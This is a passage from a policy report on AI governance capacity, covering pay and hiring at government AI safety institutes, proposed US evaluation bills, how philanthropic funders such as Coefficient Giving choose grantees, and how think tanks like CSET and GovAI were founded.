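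Britain's AI Security Institute had a much easier start. It grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. When the investor Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair that June, he found one full-time frontier AI researcher in the department. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. It had strong political support, including from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, and could offer recruits its own computing power and early access to companies' models.

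The institute uses its freedom on pay to add an allowance to a normal civil service salary. In 2025 it advertised a junior technical post at £65,000 to £75,000, made up of a £35,720 salary and a "technical talent allowance" of about £29,000 to £39,000. The most senior researchers could earn £145,000, not far below the prime minister's salary. A leading AI company would still pay them much more, but the institute only had to get close enough that people who wanted the work could afford to take it. The allowance is for technical staff, though, and most of the institute's policy staff are on ordinary civil service pay.

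These figures show that the institute can recruit, but not how long people stay, because rapid growth hides departures. An institute that hires 60 people in a year and loses 20 still grows by 40, and the 20 who leave may include the people who trained everyone else.

The European AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, with about 140 staff planned. Press reports late that year put its staff at around 85, of whom about 30 worked on applying the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The others worked on tasks such as funding research and promoting the use of AI, and many had transferred from existing Commission teams. This helps to explain why the 2025 count of safety staff included only 50 people from the office. The office hires many of its specialists as contract agents, whose basic pay can start at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances. EU salaries are exempt from national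 income tax, so the pay is better than it looks, but these contracts usually last six years at most. The office therefore has to replace these specialists regularly, even if none of them wants to leave.

| Body | Years | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1972 to 1995 | 143 at closure | $21.9 million (about $47 million in today's money) |
| CAISI | since 2023 | perhaps 40, if $10 million went entirely on staff | $10 million to $15 million |
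| UK AI Security Institute | since 2023 | over 100 technical staff in 2025 | about $80 million |
| European AI Office | since 2024 | about 85 in late 2024; 140 planned | within the Commission's budget |

Pay flexibility clearly helped the UK's AI Security Institute, but the institute also had money, computing power and ministers who wanted it to succeed. CAISI, its US counterpart, has a similar job and about an eighth of the budget. With its current budget, adopting British pay rules would let CAISI offer higher salaries but hire fewer people, and its leader might still leave within months. Political instability looks like a bigger obstacle in the US than the salary scale, though the two are hard to separate because a stable agency would also find it easier to ask Congress for money.

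### Changing sides

People often move between government, companies and nonprofits. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI and founded a research nonprofit before he became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Jade Leung went from GovAI to OpenAI, then became chief technology officer of the British institute and later the prime minister's adviser on AI. Kevin Klyman, who led the writing of the Stanford brief on universities losing talent to companies, has since gone into government.

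Governments that hire from AI companies gain knowledge that officials could not get from published documents. Someone who has helped launch a model knows which safety tests a company does properly and which it rushes before a deadline. Companies that hire former officials gain people who understand how regulators read a rule and what evidence will satisfy them. A nonprofit that hires a former official learns when a ministry will listen, and its own former staff may still answer its calls after they move into government.

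Companies hire former government staff partly for their access to officials. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so the lost revenue must have been payment for the connection.

The hope of a future job may also affect officials while still in government. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. An AI evaluator who expects to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI next year has a similar temptation to be lenient. But harsh and competent evaluators may also impress a company, which would rather have them working for it. There is no comparable study of AI officials yet.

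Governments mostly manage conflicts of interest through disclosure, bans on certain work and waiting periods. US law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that affects their finances unless they have a waiver. It also bars them for life from representing anyone else before the government on a specific case they worked on personally. Senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. Rishi Sunak, whose government created Britain's AI Safety Institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. The watchdog on former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the British government until two years after he left office.

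Strict conflict-of-interest rules also deter people from entering government. An engineer with shares in a private AI company may be unable to sell them quickly, and may forfeit unvested shares by leaving. If the engineer keeps some shares and joins CAISI, the law may bar them from work involving that company, which is the one they know best. A waiver solves the staffing problem but leaves the conflict in place. Paying public evaluators more would ease both problems a little, because they would have less need for a company job afterwards.

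### The staff that new laws would need

Congress may soon create a need for far more AI policy staff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, none of which has become law, that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. Each would also create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The three proposals differ over who would test AI models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, and the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but both rely on independent verification organisations to examine the models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Their statement, *Jacobs,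 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not estimate how many evaluators the law would need. The Congressional Budget Office usually estimates a bill's cost only after a committee has approved it, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts about five frontier labs. If each needed ten resident evaluators, the government would have to find about 50 people. At $250,000 each, they would cost $12.5 million a year, more than CAISI's entire allocation as the Associated Press reports it. If they stayed two years on average, the agency would also have to recruit 25 replacements a year, each with enough experience to challenge a company's best engineers. Ten per lab is a guess, and a lab that trains several large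 models at once might need many more.

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay critical technical experts above the General Schedule, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). If half of that money went on staff at $250,000 each, CAISI could employ 200 people. That would be a large expansion for a field whose specialist policy organisations employ several hundred people worldwide, although many of the new posts would go to engineers.

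Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. Authorisation doesn't provide the money, because Congress decides actual spending in separate bills. A permanent legal footing would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but the Office of Technology Assessment had one and Congress still stopped funding it. All the June draft's provisions on CAISI would also lapse after three years, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. A senior scientist with a secure job would have to think hard before leaving it for a centre that could lose its legal footing so soon.

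The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same draft, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its private verifiers could pay market salaries and hire without waiting for clearances, which would avoid many of the government's problems. Trahan's office also argued, in defence of the June draft, that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. But government staff must still license the verifiers and notice when one of them does sloppy work. Under the June draft, developers would hire their own verifiers, which would give the verifiers a reason to please them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that with so few labs, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself. That seems right if the government can find the staff, but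 CAISI's record this year gives reason to doubt that it can.

Private verifiers would also compete with CAISI for the same people. The competition has already begun, because the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim and colleagues report. Audit firms that need experienced evaluators by then have good reason to recruit them from the government.

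Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim criticises as very long in AI but that leaves little time for hiring. If each evaluator takes eleven months to hire and clear, the agency would have seven months to get its budget, write the job descriptions and choose its managers. The British institute took about a year to grow from one researcher to 30, with fewer hurdles and an enthusiastic prime minister. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so the Secretary would have to rely on CAISI's existing staff to decide when to use them.

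Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its views. To prevent this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its inspectors at American nuclear power plants to another site after at most seven years. Senior bank examiners who leave their agency must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined. An AI regulator could copy both rules, but rotating staff is harder with five companies than with more than fifty plant sites. Having to wait a year to take the obvious next job would also deter some of the candidates the regulator most needs.

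## How do philanthropic funders decide which organisations exist?

Most AI policy organisations that specialise in severe risks have neither customers nor an endowment, so they last only as long as donors fund them. In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the philanthropic money for work on catastrophic risks from AI. A few dozen people at Coefficient Giving and smaller funders decide who receives this money, and the way they work affects which organisations exist almost as much as the size of their budgets.

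### Who pays

The most complete public tally of these funders dates from mid-2026. It covers technical research as well as policy, and its compiler calls many of the figures best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Share of 2025 total | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | forecast by its staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | first half of the year, doubled |
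| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | middle of its announced range |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | job advertisement |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | 0% | $250 million | guess from its wider plans |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | 5% | at least $50 million | mostly announcements |

For 2025, the compiler added up the grants listed on Coefficient's website and got Longview's figure from a member of its staff. Some money is counted twice because a few of these funders give to each other.

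Coefficient Giving's own figures are similar. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. An older estimate, in Open Philanthropy's 2024 *Request for proposals*, fits less well. It put all giving motivated by AI catastrophe at probably under $200 million a year, including more than $50 million from other donors, but adding that $50 million to Coefficient's $168 million gives more than $218 million. The gap is small and may only reflect what counts as fieldbuilding, but the shares in the table are rough.

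No funder publishes a separate figure for AI policy. Jason Green-Lowe, who counted the researchers and advocates in American AI governance, wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the field more than $100 million a year. If so, policy received about a quarter of the funder's AI money.

Older foundations tend to fund a different set of groups. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation, Ford, Mellon, Omidyar and six others announced Humanity AI, a $500 million commitment over five years covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. The money is split between a pooled fund and the foundations' own grants. The pooled fund's first recipients included the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and TechEquity, which got $500,000 each, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).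 These groups work on labour, civil liberties and corporate accountability. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community-led projects on education, work and the arts, but not on democracy or security, the two themes closest to most AI policy work.

Donors whose money comes from the AI industry are harder to count. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave 163 nonprofits $50 million in October for community services, the arts and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Its separate programme on "AI resilience" is closer to policy, and Alexander Berger of Coefficient told Smith that the foundation's interests overlap a good deal with Coefficient's. Staff at AI companies also give, and could give far more if their employers list on the stock market. Nobody seems to have published a total for what the companies themselves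 pay think tanks.

### One application, step by step

Until it closed on 25 January 2026, Coefficient's call for AI governance proposals was the obvious place for a new policy group to apply. Imagine a three-person think tank that wanted $600,000 a year to draft model rules on AI incidents. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* and Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describe what would have happened next:

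- **Expression of interest.** The founders spend about an hour on a form. Most applicants hear back within a week, and Coefficient aims to answer the rest within three. Staff look mainly at whether the plan could reduce catastrophic risk, what the founders have done before and how well they make decisions.
- **Full proposal.** This takes the founders two to six hours, followed by a wait of up to three weeks.
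- **Investigation.** A grantmaker questions the founders and works out a budget with them. A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time.
- **Approval.** The grantmaker writes up the case, and senior staff usually decide within two weeks.
- **Payment.** A separate legal body, often one that manages a **donor-advised fund** (an account that gives the donor a tax deduction at once and lets the money go out later), checks the paperwork and pays. In 2024 the median wait was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for foreign universities.
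- **Renewal.** The grantmaker checks in about every six months, then investigates again before the grant ends.

The whole process takes roughly three to six months and 25 hours of the founders' time, which is little work for $600,000. The final legal checks rarely change the outcome. More than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff conditionally approved were funded, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request. A group's chances therefore depend mainly on whether one grantmaker takes an interest and can persuade a manager. Coefficient Giving says that a grantmaker with a personal or financial tie to an applicant must disclose it and may have to step aside.

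A first grant usually provided $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. If a think tank got one year of funding and the renewal investigation took three months, its founders would have nine months of results to show. Few policy groups can change a law in nine months, so the funder decides on renewal largely by judging people and plans, as it did for the first grant. In at least one of its programmes, Coefficient Giving often gives grantees it doesn't renew a final year of funding at the same rate, though it doesn't guarantee this.

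Far more people applied than Open Philanthropy's staff could handle. In October 2024, it raised the standard for passing the first stages instead of closing the call, and acknowledged that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have pursued. Most people rejected at the first stage received no feedback, so a founder with a good plan could easily have concluded that the plan was bad when the staff hadn't had time to look into it.

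### Waiting for proposals or looking for founders

Coefficient closed the call so that its staff could spend more time on gaps that no applicant had offered to fill. People in the field call reading applications "passive" grantmaking. In "active" grantmaking, the funder decides what is missing and looks for someone to build it. For example, a grantmaker might conclude that the public needs a credible scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, write a plan for it, recruit a former auditor to run it, and help that person hire a first employee.

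The old call discouraged new organisations with broad aims. But Coefficient now recruits founders through talent scouts, bounties for successful referrals and pitch days, according to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*. It can also approve funding quickly when it likes a founder. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw other mathematicians into AI safety.

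Active grantmaking can reach an official or engineer who has never thought of starting anything. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger says that helping to create a grantee takes far more work per dollar at first, but that later growth can justify it. Yet one of his main examples of an early grantee that grew is MATS, the fellowship for AI safety researchers, which received its first $250,000 in 2019. Some students had come up with MATS and were already running it as a side project. The example supports considering proposals from strangers at least as much as it supports recruiting founders.

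Berger also warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out a funder's plan. The risk is greatest when one funder has 70% of the money. If its staff overlook, say, the state officials who regulate insurance, they won't look for a founder to work with those officials, and a founder who has the idea independently now has fewer places to apply. An open call is a fairly cheap way to learn about such gaps. Coefficient expects to run more calls on governance but has set no date. Smaller funders have begun to run their own. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI, with about $10 million to give and a final decision within eight weeks.

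### Freedom to change plans

A project grant pays for specified work, while a **general support grant** can be spent however the organisation chooses. The difference matters most when politics changes. Suppose our think tank has a project grant for incident rules, and Congress suddenly takes up a licensing bill. The director has to ask the funder before moving two people to the bill, and may need an amended agreement, whereas general support would let the director move them that afternoon.

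According to Coefficient Giving, a group must also return any project money it hasn't spent or committed by the end date, unless the funder agrees to an extension. Indirect costs such as rent and accounting usually can't exceed 15% of a nonprofit's direct costs, so a project with $500,000 in direct costs could contribute at most $75,000 to overhead.

In its governance call, Coefficient set a higher standard for general support than for projects. It looked for a proven record and plans close to what the organisation had already done well. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $11.5 million in general support over two years in 2025, after an earlier grant in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The caution makes sense, since a funder can't easily assess work that nobody has planned yet. But it gives the least freedom to new groups,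 which are the most likely to find that their first plan was wrong.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

Staff at Coefficient say the field now has too few **grantmakers** (people funders employ to find, assess and recommend grants) to spend its money well. Julian Hazell, who left its AI governance team in early 2026 after two and a half years, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this full-time for AI safety. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Dividing the tally's totals by his estimate gives $9 million to $18 million per grantmaker in 2025, and $30 million to $59 million in 2026 if their number doesn't grow.

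In May, Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the case studies of young fields and now manages grantmakers at Coefficient, told potential applicants that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The hire's value therefore comes from spending the money a year sooner, and is much less than the full sum. If a year's delay reduces the money's value by a tenth, spending $30 million on time is worth $3 million, which is still more than ten times even a senior grantmaker's pay. The benefit would be larger if the most important decisions about AI will come within a few years, and smaller if the new hire chose grants badly.

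Besides reading proposals, a grantmaker may tell an applicant to drop one project and double another, find a grantee a research director, or explain an unfamiliar subject to the executives who approve grants. Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time on tasks other than grants. In *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving asks for depth in at least one of three areas: frontier AI, starting policy organisations and building political coalitions. Think tanks want nearly the same rare mix of abilities, so they compete with funders for the same people.

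Pay explains some of the difficulty. The Washington posts pay $189,000 to $280,000 in total, about what an AI company offers experienced policy staff before shares. But some of the technical people Coefficient wants could earn millions a year doing safety work at AI companies, as Berger acknowledges in his letter. Hazell mentioned other reasons: experienced people may not want to try an unfamiliar job, few outsiders see a grantmaker's successes, and the work covers too many subjects to go deep into one. Funders are also careful about whom they trust with so much money, because a busy manager can't check a judgement about a founder as easily as a draft report.

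Coefficient's staff don't entirely agree on what kind of people they lack. Hazell blamed the shortage of experienced people, but Muehlhauser said that recent graduates could do many of the jobs, and named four who had moved large sums within 18 months of joining. (Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.) Muehlhauser added, however, that Coefficient needs more experienced managers before it can take on many more beginners, so his view is close to Hazell's.

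In July, Coefficient Giving put Caleb Watney in charge of its American AI policy work (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a leading think tank that Coefficient funds, and was its co-chief executive. He may well do more good in his new job, but the institute lost one of the two people who ran it.

### Ways to manage with fewer

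Some funders give money away with hardly any full-time staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, hires people who know the field to spend a month or two assessing applicants. Manifund, a website where chosen individuals each control a small budget, made 234 grants in 2025 with about one staff member working on AI. A commenter who has assessed grants for Tallinn's fund asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient couldn't do the same, and named five organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million. The commenter argued that if this quick method works, Coefficient should copy it, and if it does harm, the fund should stop.

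Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money. It might want donors other than Coefficient, or its next project might be useful but less so than the alternatives. Sometimes the group had discovered a new need soon after its last grant, or was waiting for someone at Coefficient to have time. The last two reasons partly support the commenter, because they apply to groups that Coefficient already knows and likes. A simple rule could help many of these groups, such as letting any grantee that is meeting its goals raise its budget by 30% after a one-hour call. Another commenter suggested telling Tallinn's fund which reason applied to each applicant, which would take almost no effort.

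**Regranting**, in which a funder gives a large sum to another organisation or person to distribute, has a mixed reputation at Coefficient. In an older post, Open Philanthropy preferred one big grant to a well-placed organisation over many small, similar ones. Berger now doubts that moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's saves much effort. He is probably right about full-time staff. Regranting helps more when it brings in people who would never take a full-time grantmaking job, such as a retired committee director who could spare three weeks a year. The sums are small, though. Manifund's average grant in 2025 was about $26,000, and at that size it would take more than 38,000 grants to spend $1 billion.

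Open calls find people whom grantmakers don't know, but someone still has to read the applications, as Open Philanthropy found in 2024. Clear rules at the start reduce this work. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers an online eligibility check and explains its criteria, so unsuitable groups can rule themselves out.

Another proposal from 2026 is to pay for results, as the Ansari X Prize did when its $10 million reward drew more than $100 million of spending on private spaceflight. A judge can see whether a spacecraft has flown, but a judge awarding a prize for an AI law would have to decide whether the law was good and who deserved credit for it, which historians still can't settle for Wisconsin's welfare reform. Prizes would suit narrower problems, such as building a tamper-proof way to verify a chip's location.

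Larger and longer grants save the most time. A three-year grant of $6 million needs one investigation instead of the three needed for yearly grants of $2 million. Coefficient has moved a long way in this direction. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. It also simplified approval, so a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the investigator.

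These changes are the best available test of the shortage. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI funding might not rise dramatically in 2026, because creating new organisations takes so much staff time. By about September, the total was on course to nearly triple. Hazell estimated that the number of programme staff had grown 2 to 2.5 times over three years, so bigger grants and fewer approvals probably explain much of the increase. Coefficient still describes staff time as the main limit on its work, which is believable, but that limit evidently depends on how a funder chooses to work as well as how many people it can hire.

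A small policy group gains less from funders' fast-growing budgets than a research lab does. Redwood can spend tens of millions of dollars on computing and engineers, but a think tank with three employees would struggle to spend $20 million sensibly. Investigating the think tank's $600,000 request also takes nearly as long as investigating one ten times the size. If Coefficient rewards its staff mainly for how much money they grant, small policy groups will wait longest. Its leaders say they put results ahead of the amount spent, but with budgets growing this fast, they will often have to choose between the two.

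### Written scores and the case for advocacy

In 2025 Green-Lowe argued that AI safety funders judge applications by intuition, and that their intuition favours research over advocacy. He had a stake in the argument, since several of these funders had rejected his own advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, which then ran out of money. But he also had experience with another way of awarding funding, having worked for five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 American counties.

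Those competitions used a published scoring sheet. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever staff couldn't measure. Everyone could see the final scores and work out why each group had won or lost.

Green-Lowe found nothing like this in AI safety. The rejection letters he received from Open Philanthropy and Longview contained no scores, and he couldn't tell how many meetings with Congress or changes to a bill would have been enough. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, scored each application from -5 to +5 and funded those with an average above about 2.9, but they had no shared criteria for the scores. Among the AI grantmaking staff at five funders, he found nobody who had worked as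 a grantmaker at a conventional foundation. By his count, people with a research background outnumbered those with an advocacy background four to one.

He wanted grantmakers to be able to overrule the scores, as long as they wrote down why. He estimated the cost at about half a percent of the money granted, or at least $600,000 a year for Open Philanthropy's governance programme.

One grantmaker replied that fixed targets would distort behaviour, because a group that earned points for meetings could arrange hundreds with junior staff who had no influence. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that knowing what the inspector will check doesn't make restaurants dirtier. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria. He was wrong, since Green-Lowe could point to several foundations with published scoring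 sheets. The manager also said that his fund deliberately employs people who disagree about what matters. This is a better argument, because a single scoring sheet could lead five independent evaluators to make the same mistake.

Another manager had suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later dropped the idea because he thought nobody could estimate such numbers well. The difficulty of estimating impact is also the main obstacle to copying HomeBase. Its judges could count apartments and saw many similar programmes every year, whereas AI policy funders must compare projects as different as a legal paper and a lobbying campaign, and may never learn whether either prevented anything.

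Green-Lowe's description of grantmaking as pure intuition is also somewhat unfair. The governance call listed six criteria, from the applicant's record to the risks of the project, though these were assessed "holistically", without weights. Open Philanthropy says its grantmakers write up each grant in a formal template, so it does record its reasons, but outsiders rarely see them.

The charge that funders favour research has more support. All six subject areas in Coefficient's call involved research or analysis, such as developing policies, studying legal frameworks or modelling threats. Campaigning and lobbying weren't among them, although applicants could propose other projects. The Long-Term Future Fund once published 20 examples of grants it might make, and none was for direct political advocacy. However, Coefficient funds some lobbying and doesn't publish every grant, so outsiders can't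 work out how it divides its money between research and advocacy.

Bias is only one possible reason for the imbalance. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that it set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations because their worse tax treatment made donors' money scarce. It also doubted his group's political skills. The tax argument explains why a funder would want each lobbying dollar to achieve more, but not why it would spend so much more on yet another research paper than on the first competent lobbyist in an important state.

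Coefficient has since hired some of the kinds of people Green-Lowe said were missing. Zachary Atran came from Congressman Ted Lieu's office in March 2026, and Samantha Wright, who used to fund climate communications at the Waverley Street Foundation, joined in June, according to Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran* and *Samantha Wright* profiles. Coefficient hasn't said whether Green-Lowe's criticism influenced these hires, and it has not adopted a public scoring sheet.

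A scoring sheet wouldn't settle the dispute over advocacy, because people who disagree about research and advocacy will also disagree about how to weight the criteria. Suppose a research group scores 9 out of 10 for quality of analysis and 3 for political reach, while an advocacy group scores 5 and 8. If analysis counts for 70% of the total and political reach for 30%, the research group wins by 7.2 to 5.9. With those weights reversed, the advocacy group wins by 7.1 to 4.8. Still, publishing the weights would let applicants see which view the funder favours before they spend months preparing an application.

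Scores can also look more objective than they are. In a 2018 experiment, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 scientists to assess 25 medical research applications on the US government's standard scale. Two scores for the same application were no closer on average than two scores for different ones. The applications were all fairly good, which makes agreement harder, but an AI policy funder choosing among its best candidates has the same problem.

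Forecasts may be more useful than points. Longview says it gives donors numerical predictions about the grants it recommends. Other funders could make similar predictions about every serious applicant, including those they reject. For example, a funder might estimate a 40% chance that a legislator introduces the group's draft within a year, or a 70% chance that the group hires a capable director. After two or three years, the funder could compare its predictions with what happened. If rejected advocacy groups kept beating their forecasts while funded research groups fell short, Green-Lowe would have the evidence he lacked in 2025.

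## How do new AI policy organisations form and grow?

Most new AI policy organisations begin with one or two people who have a view on what governments are getting wrong and know people who might listen. They get a first grant, arrange a legal structure, hire a few people and try to produce something officials will use. If that works, the organisation grows until it needs managers, and eventually it needs a new leader. Four well-known organisations went through these stages in different ways.

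| Organisation | Started by | Early money | Legal home | Later size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Jason Matheny, 2019 | $55 million over five years | Georgetown University | more than 50 full-time staff by August 2021 |
| GovAI | Allan Dafoe, at Yale in 2016 | $3.8 million raised in 2021, when it left Oxford | Oxford, then a sponsor, then its own nonprofit | 40 full-time staff and $11.9 million of spending in 2025 |
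| Institute for Progress | Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp, 2022 | smaller grants from several donors | its own charity | roughly 30 staff and a budget of several million dollars |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | the Nuffield Foundation, 2018 | £5 million over five years | part of the foundation | roughly 30 staff |

All four survived, so they are better evidence of how growth can go well than of how often it does.

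### A thesis and a first grant

Before he started CSET, Matheny ran IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the forecasting tournament that Tetlock and Mellers entered. His first grant for CSET, from Open Philanthropy, was unusually large. The funder explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that demands for government action on AI would become more frequent, and that the details of that action could do a lot of good or harm. It also thought national security officials cared too much about keeping a technological lead and too little about accidents and arms races, both of which a well-advised government might avoid.

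Matheny was a large part of the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy had asked leaders in defence and intelligence about him in confidence, and concluded that they respected him. It had also seen him work for years in global health, and liked his interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Few people had both backgrounds. Open Philanthropy said the grant had to be big partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

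The funder openly acknowledged that nobody might yet understand advanced AI well enough to give useful advice, and that a new think tank may draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too early. Matheny was more confident about the market, saying at the launch that "there's huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply," according to a news report reposted as Webiography's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2024).

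Watney and Stapp had worked together at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, before opening the Institute for Progress in January 2022. They thought American policy was holding back science, skilled immigration and pandemic preparation, and that both parties neglected these subjects because neither could win an election on them. AI became a large part of the institute's work only later, when policymakers in Washington began asking about chips and data centres, a change that might have forced founders with a narrower thesis to start again.

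The Ada Lovelace Institute was started by a funder rather than a founder in this sense. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, announced it in March 2018 after talks with the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and others. The thesis, that data and AI should work for people and society, was broad enough for all of them to accept. The first director, the human rights lawyer Carly Kind, started in 2019. Unlike CSET, which had a director before it had an office, the foundation had money, partners and a name for the institute before it had anyone to decide what the staff should do.

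At this stage, organisations are usually short of time. A one-year grant leaves only about nine months of results to show at renewal, and if the founder spends four of those months hiring two analysts, the full team has five. On the same assumptions, a five-year grant gives the team 53 months. Long grants carry the opposite risk, because a funder may like a thesis that no official cares about, and the problem can then go unnoticed for years.

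### Finding a legal home

A founder can set up a charity, join a university, or use a **fiscal sponsor**. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives a project's grants, employs its staff and files its accounts, usually for a percentage of the money. Sponsorship is the quickest route. A new charity has more freedom, but its founder must arrange payroll, insurance, a board and tax status before doing much research.

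Georgetown gave CSET an affiliation that officials already trusted. In *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the university promised to combine the centre's technical expertise with its own extensive networks in security policy. A host university also provides students, libraries and help with visas, but it applies its own rules on hiring, outside jobs and overheads, which can matter a great deal.

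GovAI was a research centre at the University of Oxford when DeepMind offered its director, Allan Dafoe, a senior job in 2021. It could remain a university centre only if Dafoe held both posts, and Oxford told him he couldn't. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that the team had already considered leaving because administration would cost less outside the university and most members of its network worked elsewhere.

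Dafoe was originally going to keep co-leading GovAI while working at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement objected that an employee of an AI company would be helping to run research on how governments should regulate AI companies. By the relaunch, Ben Garfinkel was running GovAI as acting director, and Dafoe had become its president, advising it and collaborating on research.

Moving took up most of the leaders' attention. Garfinkel called managing the change GovAI's "key priority" for 2021. Over several months, the heads of policy, strategy and operations completed the exit, arranged a sponsor, redrew the organisation chart, built a website and helped raise $3.8 million. GovAI kept publishing throughout, but a smaller group could easily have lost a year's work.

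GovAI's sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the arrangement was meant to be temporary. It lasted until about 2024, since GovAI describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation. During that time the sponsor's parent charity, Effective Ventures, came under official investigation after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors. Effective Ventures later decided that all its projects should leave. A sponsored project may therefore have to move because of its sponsor's problems, even if it has done nothing wrong. Staying at Oxford would not have been much safer, because the institute that had housed GovAI there closed in 2024.

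The Ada Lovelace Institute avoided most of the work of setting up a new organisation by remaining part of the Nuffield Foundation, which already had offices, accountants and a board. The institute can also seek outside grants, but it is not a separate legal entity, so it depends on the continued support of the foundation's trustees.

### First hires and a first result

CSET used its money and Matheny's reputation to hire people who had already done similar work. Open Philanthropy named seven members of the founding team, and four of them had held senior or specialist posts in government, where they had learned from bad briefings what a useful one looked like. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch. James Baker had been chief judge of the US military's highest court. Dewey Murdick had worked at both IARPA and the Department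 of Homeland Security, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon.

A founder with $600,000 usually starts by hiring friends, or able graduates who will accept the salary and the risk. These hires need supervision from the founder, who has no time to give it. A poor hire also does more damage in a small organisation. In a team of four, that person is a quarter of the staff, and correcting their work could take the founder a day a week.

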